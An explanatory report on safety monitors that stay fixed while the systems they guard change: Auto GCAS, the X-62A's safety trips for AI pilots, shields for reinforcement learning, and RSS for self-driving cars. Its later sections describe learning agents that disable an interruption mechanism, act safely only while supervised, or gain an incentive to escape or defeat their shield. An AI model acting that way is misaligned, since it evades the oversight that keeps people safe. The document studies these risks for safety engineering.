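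Another Taiwanese F-16 disappeared off the island's east coast on the night of 6 January 2026. It had no Auto GCAS, and many people in Taiwan asked why. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes its data from the same computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. Auto GCAS has its own rule for when to act, but its sensors and computers are much less independent.

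### Keeping pilots from switching it off

Older ground-collision systems only warn the pilot, and many pilots learned to ignore the warnings or disabled the equipment because it went off too often. A system that takes over the controls is far more intrusive. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, meaning a recovery when there was no collision to avoid, would probably make pilots turn it off.

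Its designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To apply the second requirement, they needed a threshold for how early a recovery could begin. Hobbs and colleagues describe a measure called *time available*, which is zero if the recovery begins so late that the aircraft just scrapes the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They also rated its timing and their own anxiety. The researchers concluded that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available would not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

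In the 30-degree dive above, the aircraft descends 100 metres per second, so 1.5 seconds gives 150 metres of extra height. The system can use some of that as a buffer against errors in the map or the prediction. More protection than that would require the system to interrupt pilots who were still flying deliberately.

Low-level flight leaves even less room, so pilots can switch from the normal setting to one with minimal buffers, which gives less protection. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if the system detects a fault in equipment it relies on. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the whole system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped to win pilots' trust.

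Before the system entered service, the Air Force tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups, and Air Combat Command reports that none failed. That is good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but weaker evidence of how often the system interrupts ordinary missions. Judging that would require the number of false fly-ups per flying hour in service.

### A new pilot is easy, a new aircraft is not

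The system guarded by Auto GCAS changes whenever a different pilot flies the F-16. Auto GCAS does not need retuning for each pilot, because its prediction starts from the aircraft's current state and assumes that the pilot will do nothing useful from then on. By 2016 the Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s, whose pilots varied in skill and habits.

Moving Auto GCAS to another version of the same aircraft can take years. The first F-16s to receive it had digital flight controls, so the system could send its commands through software. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue controls. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that the installation needs new wiring, structural work and a special flight control computer that combines digital and analogue technology. Taiwan finished a large upgrade of 139 of these aircraft in 2023 without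 adding Auto GCAS. In January 2026 its defence minister hoped to begin installing the system at the end of that year and finish by the end of 2027. The 66 new F-16s Taiwan has ordered will arrive with it installed.

More armed forces are paying for this work. The US Navy is to begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

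### From fighters to small drones and Cessnas

NASA adapted the method to small drones, and then to light aircraft. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a version for all classes of aircraft, with more detailed terrain maps, better models of how each vehicle performs, and escape maneuvers in several directions. NASA also put the algorithms into a tablet app, which can only warn the pilot.

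The vehicle model is the part that designers most obviously have to replace. Suppose a light aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at 50 metres per second and its autopilot can pull 2g. By the earlier formula, it needs about 34 metres of height to level out. A monitor still set for the F-16's 5g would calculate less than 9 metres and start the recovery far too late. The rule "act when the escape path is about to touch the ground" would still be correct, but the monitor would be applying it to the wrong predicted path.

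A light aircraft also needs different escape manoeuvres. A fighter can pull up so hard that it can safely get close to a mountain before the monitor has to act. A light aircraft climbs more gently, so the monitor has to act earlier, perhaps while the pilot is still flying normally, which causes more false alarms. One remedy is to predict several escape paths at once and intervene only when the last usable one is about to be lost. For example, if the aircraft cannot climb over a ridge but can still turn away from it, the monitor does not need to intervene yet. The F-16 has one recovery manoeuvre, while experimental designs for small drones and cargo aircraft consider three or more.

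NASA built its ground-collision module into a larger safety framework called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). According to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), its designers tried to keep the framework independent of any particular aircraft by putting each aircraft's details behind a software layer called the *coupler*. But to study the module on a Cessna 172, a light aircraft, Hook, Urban and colleagues still had to tune the prediction to the aircraft and build an autopilot to fly the recoveries (*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle*, 2025).

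| Part of the monitor | F-16 | Cessna 172 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for acting | Recover when the escape path is about to touch the buffered terrain | The same rule, applied to the last escape still open |
| Escape | Roll level and pull up at 5g | Climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right |
| Performance model | Fitted to the F-16 | Retuned to a simulated Cessna |
| Control of the recovery | The fighter's flight control system | A recovery autopilot built for the study |
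| Terrain | Stored digital map | Stored digital map |
| Protection from false alarms near airports | No recovery during landing | No recovery inside rectangles drawn around runways |

The terrain data are the easiest part to share, because the height of the ground doesn't depend on the aircraft. The data still have to cover the region where each aircraft flies, and the buffer has to suit that aircraft.

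Hook and colleagues then tested misses and false alarms separately. For misses, they simulated more than 60,000 random combinations of flight conditions and terrain, and the system prevented a crash in 98.45 per cent of them. Many of the failures happened near the aircraft's stall speed, over very mountainous ground. Left-turning escapes succeeded slightly less often than right-turning ones (96.61 per cent against 98.78), and the researchers had already found that the predicted path drifted from the simulated aircraft's real path in left turns. An error in the performance model therefore probably reduced protection somewhat, even though the rule for acting was sound.

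To test for false alarms, they replayed position records from more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s, totalling over 3,000 hours. In 34 per cent of the flights, the monitor would have taken over unnecessarily at least once. Most of these interventions were near airports, often while pilots were practising circuits, touch-and-go landings or emergency landings. In one month's data, the rectangles around runways raised the share of flights with no intervention from 40 to 66 per cent.

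The method may have caused some of the false alarms. The records give positions about once a second at best, so the researchers had to estimate the bank angle, and they ignored the wind. LeClair and colleagues got better results with a version of EVAA on a real light aircraft. In 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, they found few nuisance interventions, including near airports, and the system avoided the terrain when they re-created past fatal accidents. They also found critical deficiencies in the EVAA software.

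Both studies suggest that good protection carries over to a new aircraft more easily than a low rate of false alarms does. The ground is equally dangerous to a fighter and a Cessna, but they normally fly near it in different ways. A student practising landings, for example, repeatedly descends toward the ground on purpose, which the monitor could mistake for an impending crash.

A civil aircraft also needs protection from a faulty monitor. LeClair and colleagues propose that Auto GCAS should send its commands through a certified autopilot with independent limits. If the monitor fails and commands an absurd manoeuvre, the autopilot will carry it out only at normal rates, and the pilot can disconnect it. The safeguard therefore manoeuvres the aircraft more gently than it would a fighter, but its mistakes are less likely to cause a crash.

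openGCAS's *Ground Collision Avoidance in an RTA architecture* sets out the division between shared and replaceable parts most plainly. openGCAS is an open-source project, linked to the US Federal Aviation Administration, that writes ground-collision software for light aircraft. Its architecture has the monitor, fallback and switch of the Simplex design, and it is the same whether a person or an autopilot normally flies the aircraft. The performance models, on the other hand, are specific to each type of aircraft, starting with openGCAS's model of the Cessna 182, and users can plug in terrain data in several formats.

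### Changing AI pilots on the X-62A

Almost all the evidence so far comes from human pilots. The X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, has flown with AI pilots that its engineers changed often. Its monitor, which is different from Auto GCAS, is a set of *safety trips* that check more than 200 limits on how the aircraft is flying. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot.

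These trips first proved effective in the late 1990s, long before the aircraft carried machine learning. In 2022 the aircraft received major new hardware and software to run AI models, but The Air Current reports that the core system of trips did not change. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, said that the trips "protect the airplane very, very well", and that the school rated every AI flight as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. Gray helped to run the tests, so his assessment is not independent, but he was also aboard the aircraft.

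The AI flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first upload of the programme's AI software to early December 2022. By September 2023 an AI pilot was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that in between, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. AFRL adds that engineers could swap one set of algorithms for another in minutes, and that pilots sometimes completed tests for two programmes within hours of each other.

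This is close to the ideal test of the reuse claim, because the monitor stayed fixed while the system it guarded kept changing. The AI pilots could not have changed that quickly if every version had required a new proof. But the number of changed lines is a poor measure of how different the AI pilots were, and it does not show how often the trips intervened. Without a count of interventions, we cannot tell whether the trips caught many dangerous commands or the AI pilots rarely gave any.

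The safety pilots could disconnect the AI themselves, although Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. They were also the last part of the fallback, because each trip ended with them taking control. An uncrewed aircraft with the same 200 limits would need something else to take over.

The testers also increased the difficulty in stages, even though they had a trusted monitor. According to the school's deputy commandant, quoted in DefenseScoop (2024), the AI flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and only then nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety record reflects the trips, the safety pilots and this gradual approach together, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

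### A willing pilot and a hazard that stays put

Fighter pilots may dislike an unnecessary fly-up, but they want Auto GCAS to keep them from hitting the ground, and they have no reason to search for a dive it would miss. The designers could therefore give them an off switch, and were right to do so. If a guarded system might gain something by escaping its monitor, the designers could not give it such a switch, and the monitor's past miss rate would be a poor guide once the system began to look for gaps. The X-62A flights also leave open how well a monitor would hold up against such a system, because the AI pilots' task was to win a dogfight and did not include defeating the safety trips.

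The hazard is also unusually simple. "Do not hit the ground" is a complete specification for Auto GCAS, and surveyors can map the ground in advance. Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent because the other aircraft moves. They account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses by AFRL's figures, and Auto GCAS is not designed to prevent them. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed a combined system for both dangers and flew it successfully in 2017. The Air Force could not put it into service because each aircraft needs the others' positions and speeds, and the fleet had no suitable encrypted data link to share them.

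## Shields for reinforcement learning: rules for the whole environment

Shields are monitors for systems that, unlike the trained pilots Auto GCAS protects, are still learning by trial and error and may try almost anything. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions in an environment and after each one receives a *reward*, a number that rates the result. Over many attempts, it adjusts its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect more reward.

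A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the situations it encounters. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in a closed corridor and rewards it for arriving quickly, so it learns to drive at full speed. The company then moves it to a loading dock that looks much the same but ends in a drop. Nothing in its training gave the robot a reason to slow down there, so it would have to fall before it learned anything about the drop.

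The difference between where an agent is trained and where it is used can be much harder to see. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients, using eight learning methods that are supposed to respect safety limits. Policies that kept the training patients within the limits often failed to do so for new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin.

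Engineers write the hazards of the deployment environment into the shield, which is separate from the agent, so the agent doesn't need to have encountered them before.

### From a written rule to a list of allowed actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from two inputs. The first is the specification, written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what may happen and when. The second is an *abstraction*, a simplified model of what the environment can do after each action. The abstraction can leave out the rewards and even the probabilities, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do.

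A program turns these inputs into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round the environment may choose any outcome that the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the specification. The program works backwards from a list of the states that break the specification. It adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a listed state, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The remaining states form a safe set like the one in the Simplex design, and the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a safe state. Every safe state has at least one such action, so the calculation also supplies the fallback.

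One example is a 100-litre water tank. The open valve lets in one or two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank must never run dry or fill up completely. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add six litres and fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules and the flow rates, so nobody had to work it out by hand.

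Engineers can place the shield before the agent, where it limits the agent to a list of allowed actions, or after the agent, where it replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one. The second arrangement also works for an already trained agent, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

### A robot near a drop

Suppose the loading dock is a row of cells numbered 0 to 9, with the drop at 10. The robot has a speed of 0, 1 or 2. At each step it may change its speed by at most one, and it then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed.

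In cell 9 at speed 2, the robot can slow down only to speed 1, which takes it to cell 10. That state is already lost, although the robot is still on solid ground. In cell 8 at speed 2, it can slow to 1, reach cell 9 and stop there at the next step, so that state is safe. The backward calculation adds no other states to the list, and 29 of the 30 combinations of cell and speed are safe. The shield then allows these new speeds near the drop:

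| Cell | Robot now at speed 0 | Robot now at speed 1 | Robot now at speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 7 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | Lost |

A robot in cell 7 at speed 1 may not speed up, even though the drop is three cells away, because that would take it to cell 9 at speed 2. A monitor that checked only one step ahead would allow the move, since the robot would still be on the dock after that step.

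The same shield can guard the agent from the closed corridor, which always chooses to accelerate. The robot starts at rest in cell 0 and moves to cells 1, 3, 5 and 7. There the shield cuts its speed to 1, and the robot rolls through cell 8 and stops in cell 9. The agent is as well protected as one that had trained beside the drop for months, but it is less useful because it will stay at the edge, still choosing to accelerate, until somebody gives it a better policy.

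The same shield also works for many tasks. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers can leave out any feature that doesn't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. If the robot's owner sends it to cell 4 instead of cell 9, the table above stays the same.

### The first experiments and the price in reward

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their method on small simulated problems. A robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Other agents drove a car around a block, steered a submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest*, and controlled the water tank. Computing the shields for the grid, the car and the tank took at most about two seconds.

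The shielded agents kept to the rules throughout, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. Shielding did not lower the agents' rewards. The submarine scored about as well with a shield as without one, and in most of the other tests the shielded agents learned faster, probably because fewer of their attempts ended in disaster. For the tank, the researchers tried two learning algorithms, and both found the best policy sooner with a shield. This is an early but mild test of reuse, because the proof already covers any learner that might control the tank.

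A shield can still reduce the reward an agent earns. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, points out that an agent that can never try some action in some state may learn a worse policy than it would without restrictions. Chen proposes a supervisor that bans an action only after certain sequences of earlier actions. For example, it could forbid a wheeled robot to turn right twice in a row but still let it turn right at every spot. Designers can check in advance that such a rule still allows the best policy, but only if the environment is fully known and has no randomness. The remedy also doesn't help when an action is fatal regardless of earlier actions, as speeding up is for a robot in cell 7 at speed 1.

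### When some risk is unavoidable

The game assumes that anything that can go wrong will go wrong at the worst time. Suppose the robot's brakes sometimes fail for one step, so that it keeps its old speed. The environment can make them fail every time, and any moving robot eventually goes over the edge, so the shield can only allow the robot to stand still.

A *probabilistic shield* uses the likelihood of each outcome instead. For every action it calculates the risk of an eventual violation, on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and it forbids the action if the risk exceeds a threshold. Say the brakes fail 10 per cent of the time. A robot that arrives in cell 8 at speed 2 goes over at once if they fail. If they work, it rolls into cell 9 at speed 1 and has to brake again, with another 10 per cent chance of failure. Its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent.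 The same reasoning for the other cells gives:

| Cell where a robot at speed 1 speeds up | Risk of falling, even if it brakes at every later step |
|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 6 | 19% |
| 5 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% |

The robot may speed up as far as cell 4 with a threshold of 5 per cent, but only as far as cell 2 with a threshold of 1 per cent. People have to choose the threshold, and a lower one makes the robot slower.

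The threshold applies to each action separately, so the chance of an accident on the whole trip can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that takes four steps, choosing at each between a safe action and one with a 10 per cent risk. The total risk should stay at or below 10 per cent. A shield that assesses each action separately can allow the risky one every time, because the agent could choose only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

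Shields can avoid this by tracking risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state and uses it to determine which actions are allowed. The shield then still permits the best safe policy, provided the designers know the probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent an explicit risk budget.

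The simpler kind, with a threshold for each action, still does well in tests. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a slippery grid beside lava, where each slippery tile had a 0.1 probability of pushing them off course. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, they eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In a second grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, and the shield was designed for an opponent that always makes the move worst for the agent. Here the shield improved reward as well as safety, because the shielded agent soon learned the task while the unshielded one never learned to evade the opponent.

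### Keeping the shield and changing the rest

These tests compare agents with and without a shield, so they are not tests of reuse.

Kwon and colleagues come closest to such a test. They put one shield design around all eight of their learning methods, across three combinations of diabetes type and treatment and three age groups, for 72 settings in all. None of the agents needed retraining. For the strongest learning methods, the shield increased the time patients' glucose stayed in the target range by 13 to 14 per cent. This is good evidence that a shield can help agents it was not tailored to, though all the patients were simulated.

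However, their shield is not backed by a proof. A neural network predicts how each likely recommendation would change the patient's glucose, and the shield lowers the score of any that would lead to unsafe levels. The network adapts to each patient using a sample of that patient's data, so part of the monitor changes with the environment. To allow for prediction errors, the shield sets its lower glucose limit at 80 milligrams per decilitre, above the clinical limit of 70. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and recommends sugar whatever the network predicts.

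The protection still depends on the agent in two ways. Between 60 and 80, the researchers switch off the predictive check, because small errors there made the shield over-react, and rely on the agent's own policy. The shield also lowers the probability of a risky action without forbidding it. It subtracts a penalty from the logarithm of the action's probability, so a penalty of 5, for example, would divide the odds of the action by about 150. That is enough if the agent was undecided, but an upgraded agent that preferred the action by a thousand to one would still choose it about seven times as often as the alternative.

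*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) presents a shield that can be used in different environments without a new proof. The shield contains unknown quantities, and its safety proof holds for a range of their values. In one case study, a train controller has to adapt quickly to circuits with different slopes, and the same shield works for all of them. The agent is allowed a small probability of error in each training run, and these probabilities add up. With a limit of one in 100,000 per run, the probability of an error over a thousand runs is guaranteed only to be at most one in 100.

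### Hazards outside the model

A shield can protect against hazards that the agent never met in training, but Könighofer and colleagues say that it cannot prevent harm from a safety-relevant feature that its model lacks. Suppose the drop on the loading dock is at cell 9, but the map puts it at cell 10. The shield then lets a robot in cell 6 speed up and enter cell 8 at speed 2, where it can no longer stop before the drop.

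The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues builds this limit into its mathematics. If the real environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won and nothing further is required of the shield, so the guarantee ends there. Without this convention, no shield could exist for an environment that may do anything at all.

Leaving out a whole kind of harm is more serious than getting a number wrong. In one environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, but a box blocks the way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. A shield with the rule "do not hit a wall" would allow both. Someone could add a rule about boxes, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* calls listing all such constraints laborious and brittle, and argues that agents need a general tendency to avoid side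 effects.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, collect examples from real products. A self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules may still drive through a puddle and soak them. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. Developers had tested these machines, and they probably would not have thought of puddles or hair if they had been writing a shield instead.

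Rules can also be too broad. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that refused to move. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds. Engineers can correct a separate shield in this way without retraining the agent, but only after somebody notices the problem.

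The experiments with shields provide little evidence of how often this happens. They count only violations of rules the designers wrote, so harms that no rule covers don't appear in the results. The scope claim is therefore sound for known hazards where the system is used, such as the drop, but unsupported for other hazards.

Omissions from a shield's specification are more harmful when the agent learns, because it searches for whatever earns reward. Another environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* contains a tile that stops the agent half of the time and a button that disables the tile. An agent that maximises its reward takes a detour to press the button. A shield that reduces its agent's reward creates the same incentive to disable it, so its designers must keep its controls out of the agent's reach or include them in the specification.

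### Too many states, and what replaces the exact model

The second limit is the number of states. The dock has 30 states with one robot. With two robots, each combination of their states is a separate state, which makes 900. Six robots make 729 million, and seven make almost 22 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer say their own software is restricted to small problems because it lists every state individually.

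The usual reply is to simplify the model. A shield for collisions can ignore the robots' cargo, their destinations and the temperature. The guarantee still holds as long as the simpler model allows for everything dangerous that the real environment can do. Pranger and Könighofer warn that finding such a model can take considerable effort and expertise. It also depends on knowing in advance what matters for safety, which includes the temperature if the floor can freeze.

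*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that handles continuous positions and movements, like those of real robots, instead of dividing the world into separate states. The researchers check beforehand that the shield will always be able to find a safe action. In a navigation task and a simulation with several agents, the shield kept the agents safe without reducing how often they succeeded.

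A third reply is to learn the model from experience. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts without the true probabilities and is recomputed as the agent gathers data. In most test environments, it allowed about as many violations as a shield with the true model. The agent's reward dropped at the first update, after 1,000 attempts, and recovered as the policy adapted. The paper also notes that the agent collects no data about states that the shield keeps it out of. If the early model wrongly marks a safe area as dangerous, the agent may never find out.

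Some shields learn to estimate danger directly, without a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) extend an existing method that needs no complete model but looks only one or a few steps ahead. On the dock, a one-step check would let the robot speed up in cell 7. Their version estimates the probability that a whole course of action will end safely. On navigation tasks in LogiCity, a simulated city, it made training considerably safer, and the agents performed their tasks as well as before.

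The guarantee gets weaker with each step away from an exact model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a limit on the expected harm during training, but the limit depends on how accurate the learned estimate is. An estimate learned from one agent's experience may also be poor in situations a new agent gets into. A shield that relies on one therefore needs retesting after an upgrade, unlike the exact shield for the dock.

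Even an exact shield may be hard for people to check, which weakens the claim that monitors are simple. Computing the shield produces a very large table, and Rieder, Pranger and colleagues observe that the shield's decisions can be about as hard to interpret as those of the learned agent. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they summarise shields as decision trees, which are several orders of magnitude smaller. An engineer could notice from such a tree that a hazard is missing, which no proof about the table would reveal.

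### Taking the shield away after training

Alshiekh and colleagues advise keeping the shield even after an agent learns to stay within the rules. When the shield replaces a forbidden action, the agent may receive the reward for the replacement, which gives it no reason to stop proposing the forbidden action. Punishing the agent for each forbidden proposal discourages such proposals but does not guarantee that none remain in the final policy.

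Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, tested the version with punishment on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their supervisor divided the track into 2.5-centimetre squares and the car's heading into 41 directions, which gives 65,600 states per square metre, and worked backwards from the track's edges to find the safe states. When the agent chose an unsafe steering angle, a simple controller steered towards the centre line instead, and the agent received a penalty of 1, which was its only reward signal.

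In simulation, the researchers trained agents on four tracks and then removed the supervisor for 20 test laps, repeating the experiment three times. On one track, agents trained with the supervisor completed 95 per cent of their laps, against 70 per cent for agents that had learned by crashing. The supervised agents needed 6,000 training steps instead of 40,000. A real car learned to drive in about ten minutes, over two laps, without crashing. It then drove the track unsupervised in 32.5 seconds, three seconds faster than an agent trained in simulation, and completed laps on a second track it had not seen.

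Training with the supervisor produced better drivers. But avoiding a crash on 95 per cent of 60 laps means crashing about three times, on a track that the agents had trained on. The supervisor had prevented every crash during training. The agents learned to create fewer hazards, but they still needed the monitor.

The cars also could not tell whether the supervisor was on, because their only input was 20 distance measurements from a laser scanner. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an environment where the agent can tell whether it is supervised. One tile carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present, so an agent that maximises its reward learns to avoid the tile under supervision and to cross it otherwise. If such an agent behaved safely under a shield, that would be poor evidence of how it would behave without one.

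## Automated driving: a distance rule that checks any driver

A shield that had to protect a self-driving car from everything other drivers might do would have to keep it parked. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by others has nowhere to go if one swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) addresses this problem with a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three, who worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, aimed for a car that never causes an accident, though it could still be in one caused by someone else.

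Tort law has a similar standard, the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. A driver must therefore allow for other people's ordinary mistakes, but not for every conceivable one. RSS turns this into five rules precise enough for a computer to check. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or force its way through just because it has the right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

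These rules apply to the car's movements, whatever software chose them. Manheim, who used RSS as the example of a provable limit, points out that developers may build any driving policy within it. RSS is therefore a natural candidate for a monitor that could outlast upgrades to the driving software.

### The following distance

The first rule is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and at worst it is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes to a stop. The gap was safe if the cars don't touch even in this case, so the smallest safe gap is

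*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- *v*, the speed of the car behind, and *w*, the speed of the car in front
- *ρ*, the response time of the car behind
- *a*, the hardest it might accelerate during that time
- *b*, the braking that it guarantees to deliver afterwards
- *B*, the hardest braking that it expects from the car in front

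In one example, two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 15.375 metres before it brakes, reaches 31.5 m/s, and needs another 124.03 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the gap must be at least 15 + 0.375 + 124.03 − 56.25 ≈ 83 metres.

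Under RSS, any shorter gap is *dangerous* and requires a *proper response*. The car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, then must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It may not set off from a stop while the gap is still too short. An induction like the one for Simplex shows that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than *B* or drive backwards.

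Under RSS, two cars meeting head-on in the same lane must both brake, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. Suppose each is travelling at 15 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the car in its proper lane brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², the gap between them must be at least 95 metres.

In traffic, the monitor calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest. This works because the limits never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if RSS also required a driver to speed up a little when another car approached fast from behind, the driver might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another. The monitor would then have to consider all the cars together, which takes much more computing and needs a different proof.

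### How hard will the other car brake?

Nobody in the car behind knows how good the front car's brakes are, so *B* is an assumption. *b* is also an assumption on a road that may be wet. The table changes only these two values from the example. The last column gives the most cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if each were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Own guaranteed braking | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
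|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 27 m | 3,380 |
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 64 m | 1,560 |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 83 m | 1,230 |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 94 m | 1,090 |
| No limit | 4 m/s² | 139 m | 750 |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 42 m | 2,310 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 21 m | 4,130 |

The row with no limit treats the front car as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow a normal flow of traffic. Even 83 metres is much longer than the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach, which is 60 metres at this speed. Other drivers would keep moving into the space, and the monitor would have to brake each time to restore it.

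The distances in the optimistic rows are unsafe if the front car brakes harder than assumed. Suppose the designers assume that nobody brakes harder than 4 m/s², so their car follows at 27 metres. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s². If their car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car about three seconds after the front car started braking, while going about 55 km/h faster. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about how hard the front car would brake was false.

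Designers cannot calculate which row to choose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of each other. They could differ between human and computer drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the RSS rule in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving machines, and proves that it prevents collisions along the lane. It also turns the model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof, uses the code to drive simulated cars, and compares their motion with the model using monitors. Any disagreement points to a fault in the model. Such tests can find a mistake in the mathematics, but they are little help in judging whether 8 m/s² is the right value for a real road. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rule, reports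 that researchers have calibrated RSS for real roads using recordings of ordinary car-following.

RSS can also guard a human driver. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts it to driver assistance, where the car brakes preventively for the driver. The original safe distance was based on a braking profile that suits a robot, so the adaptation substitutes another profile and keeps the rest of the framework. Safety is mathematically guaranteed when everyone on the road complies with the framework.

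### A rule instead of a billion hours of driving

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a formal rule partly because road tests go out of date with every upgrade. They put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at about one in a million per hour, and think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. If the developers changed one line of the planning software, they would have to start again, because the change might have introduced a fault.

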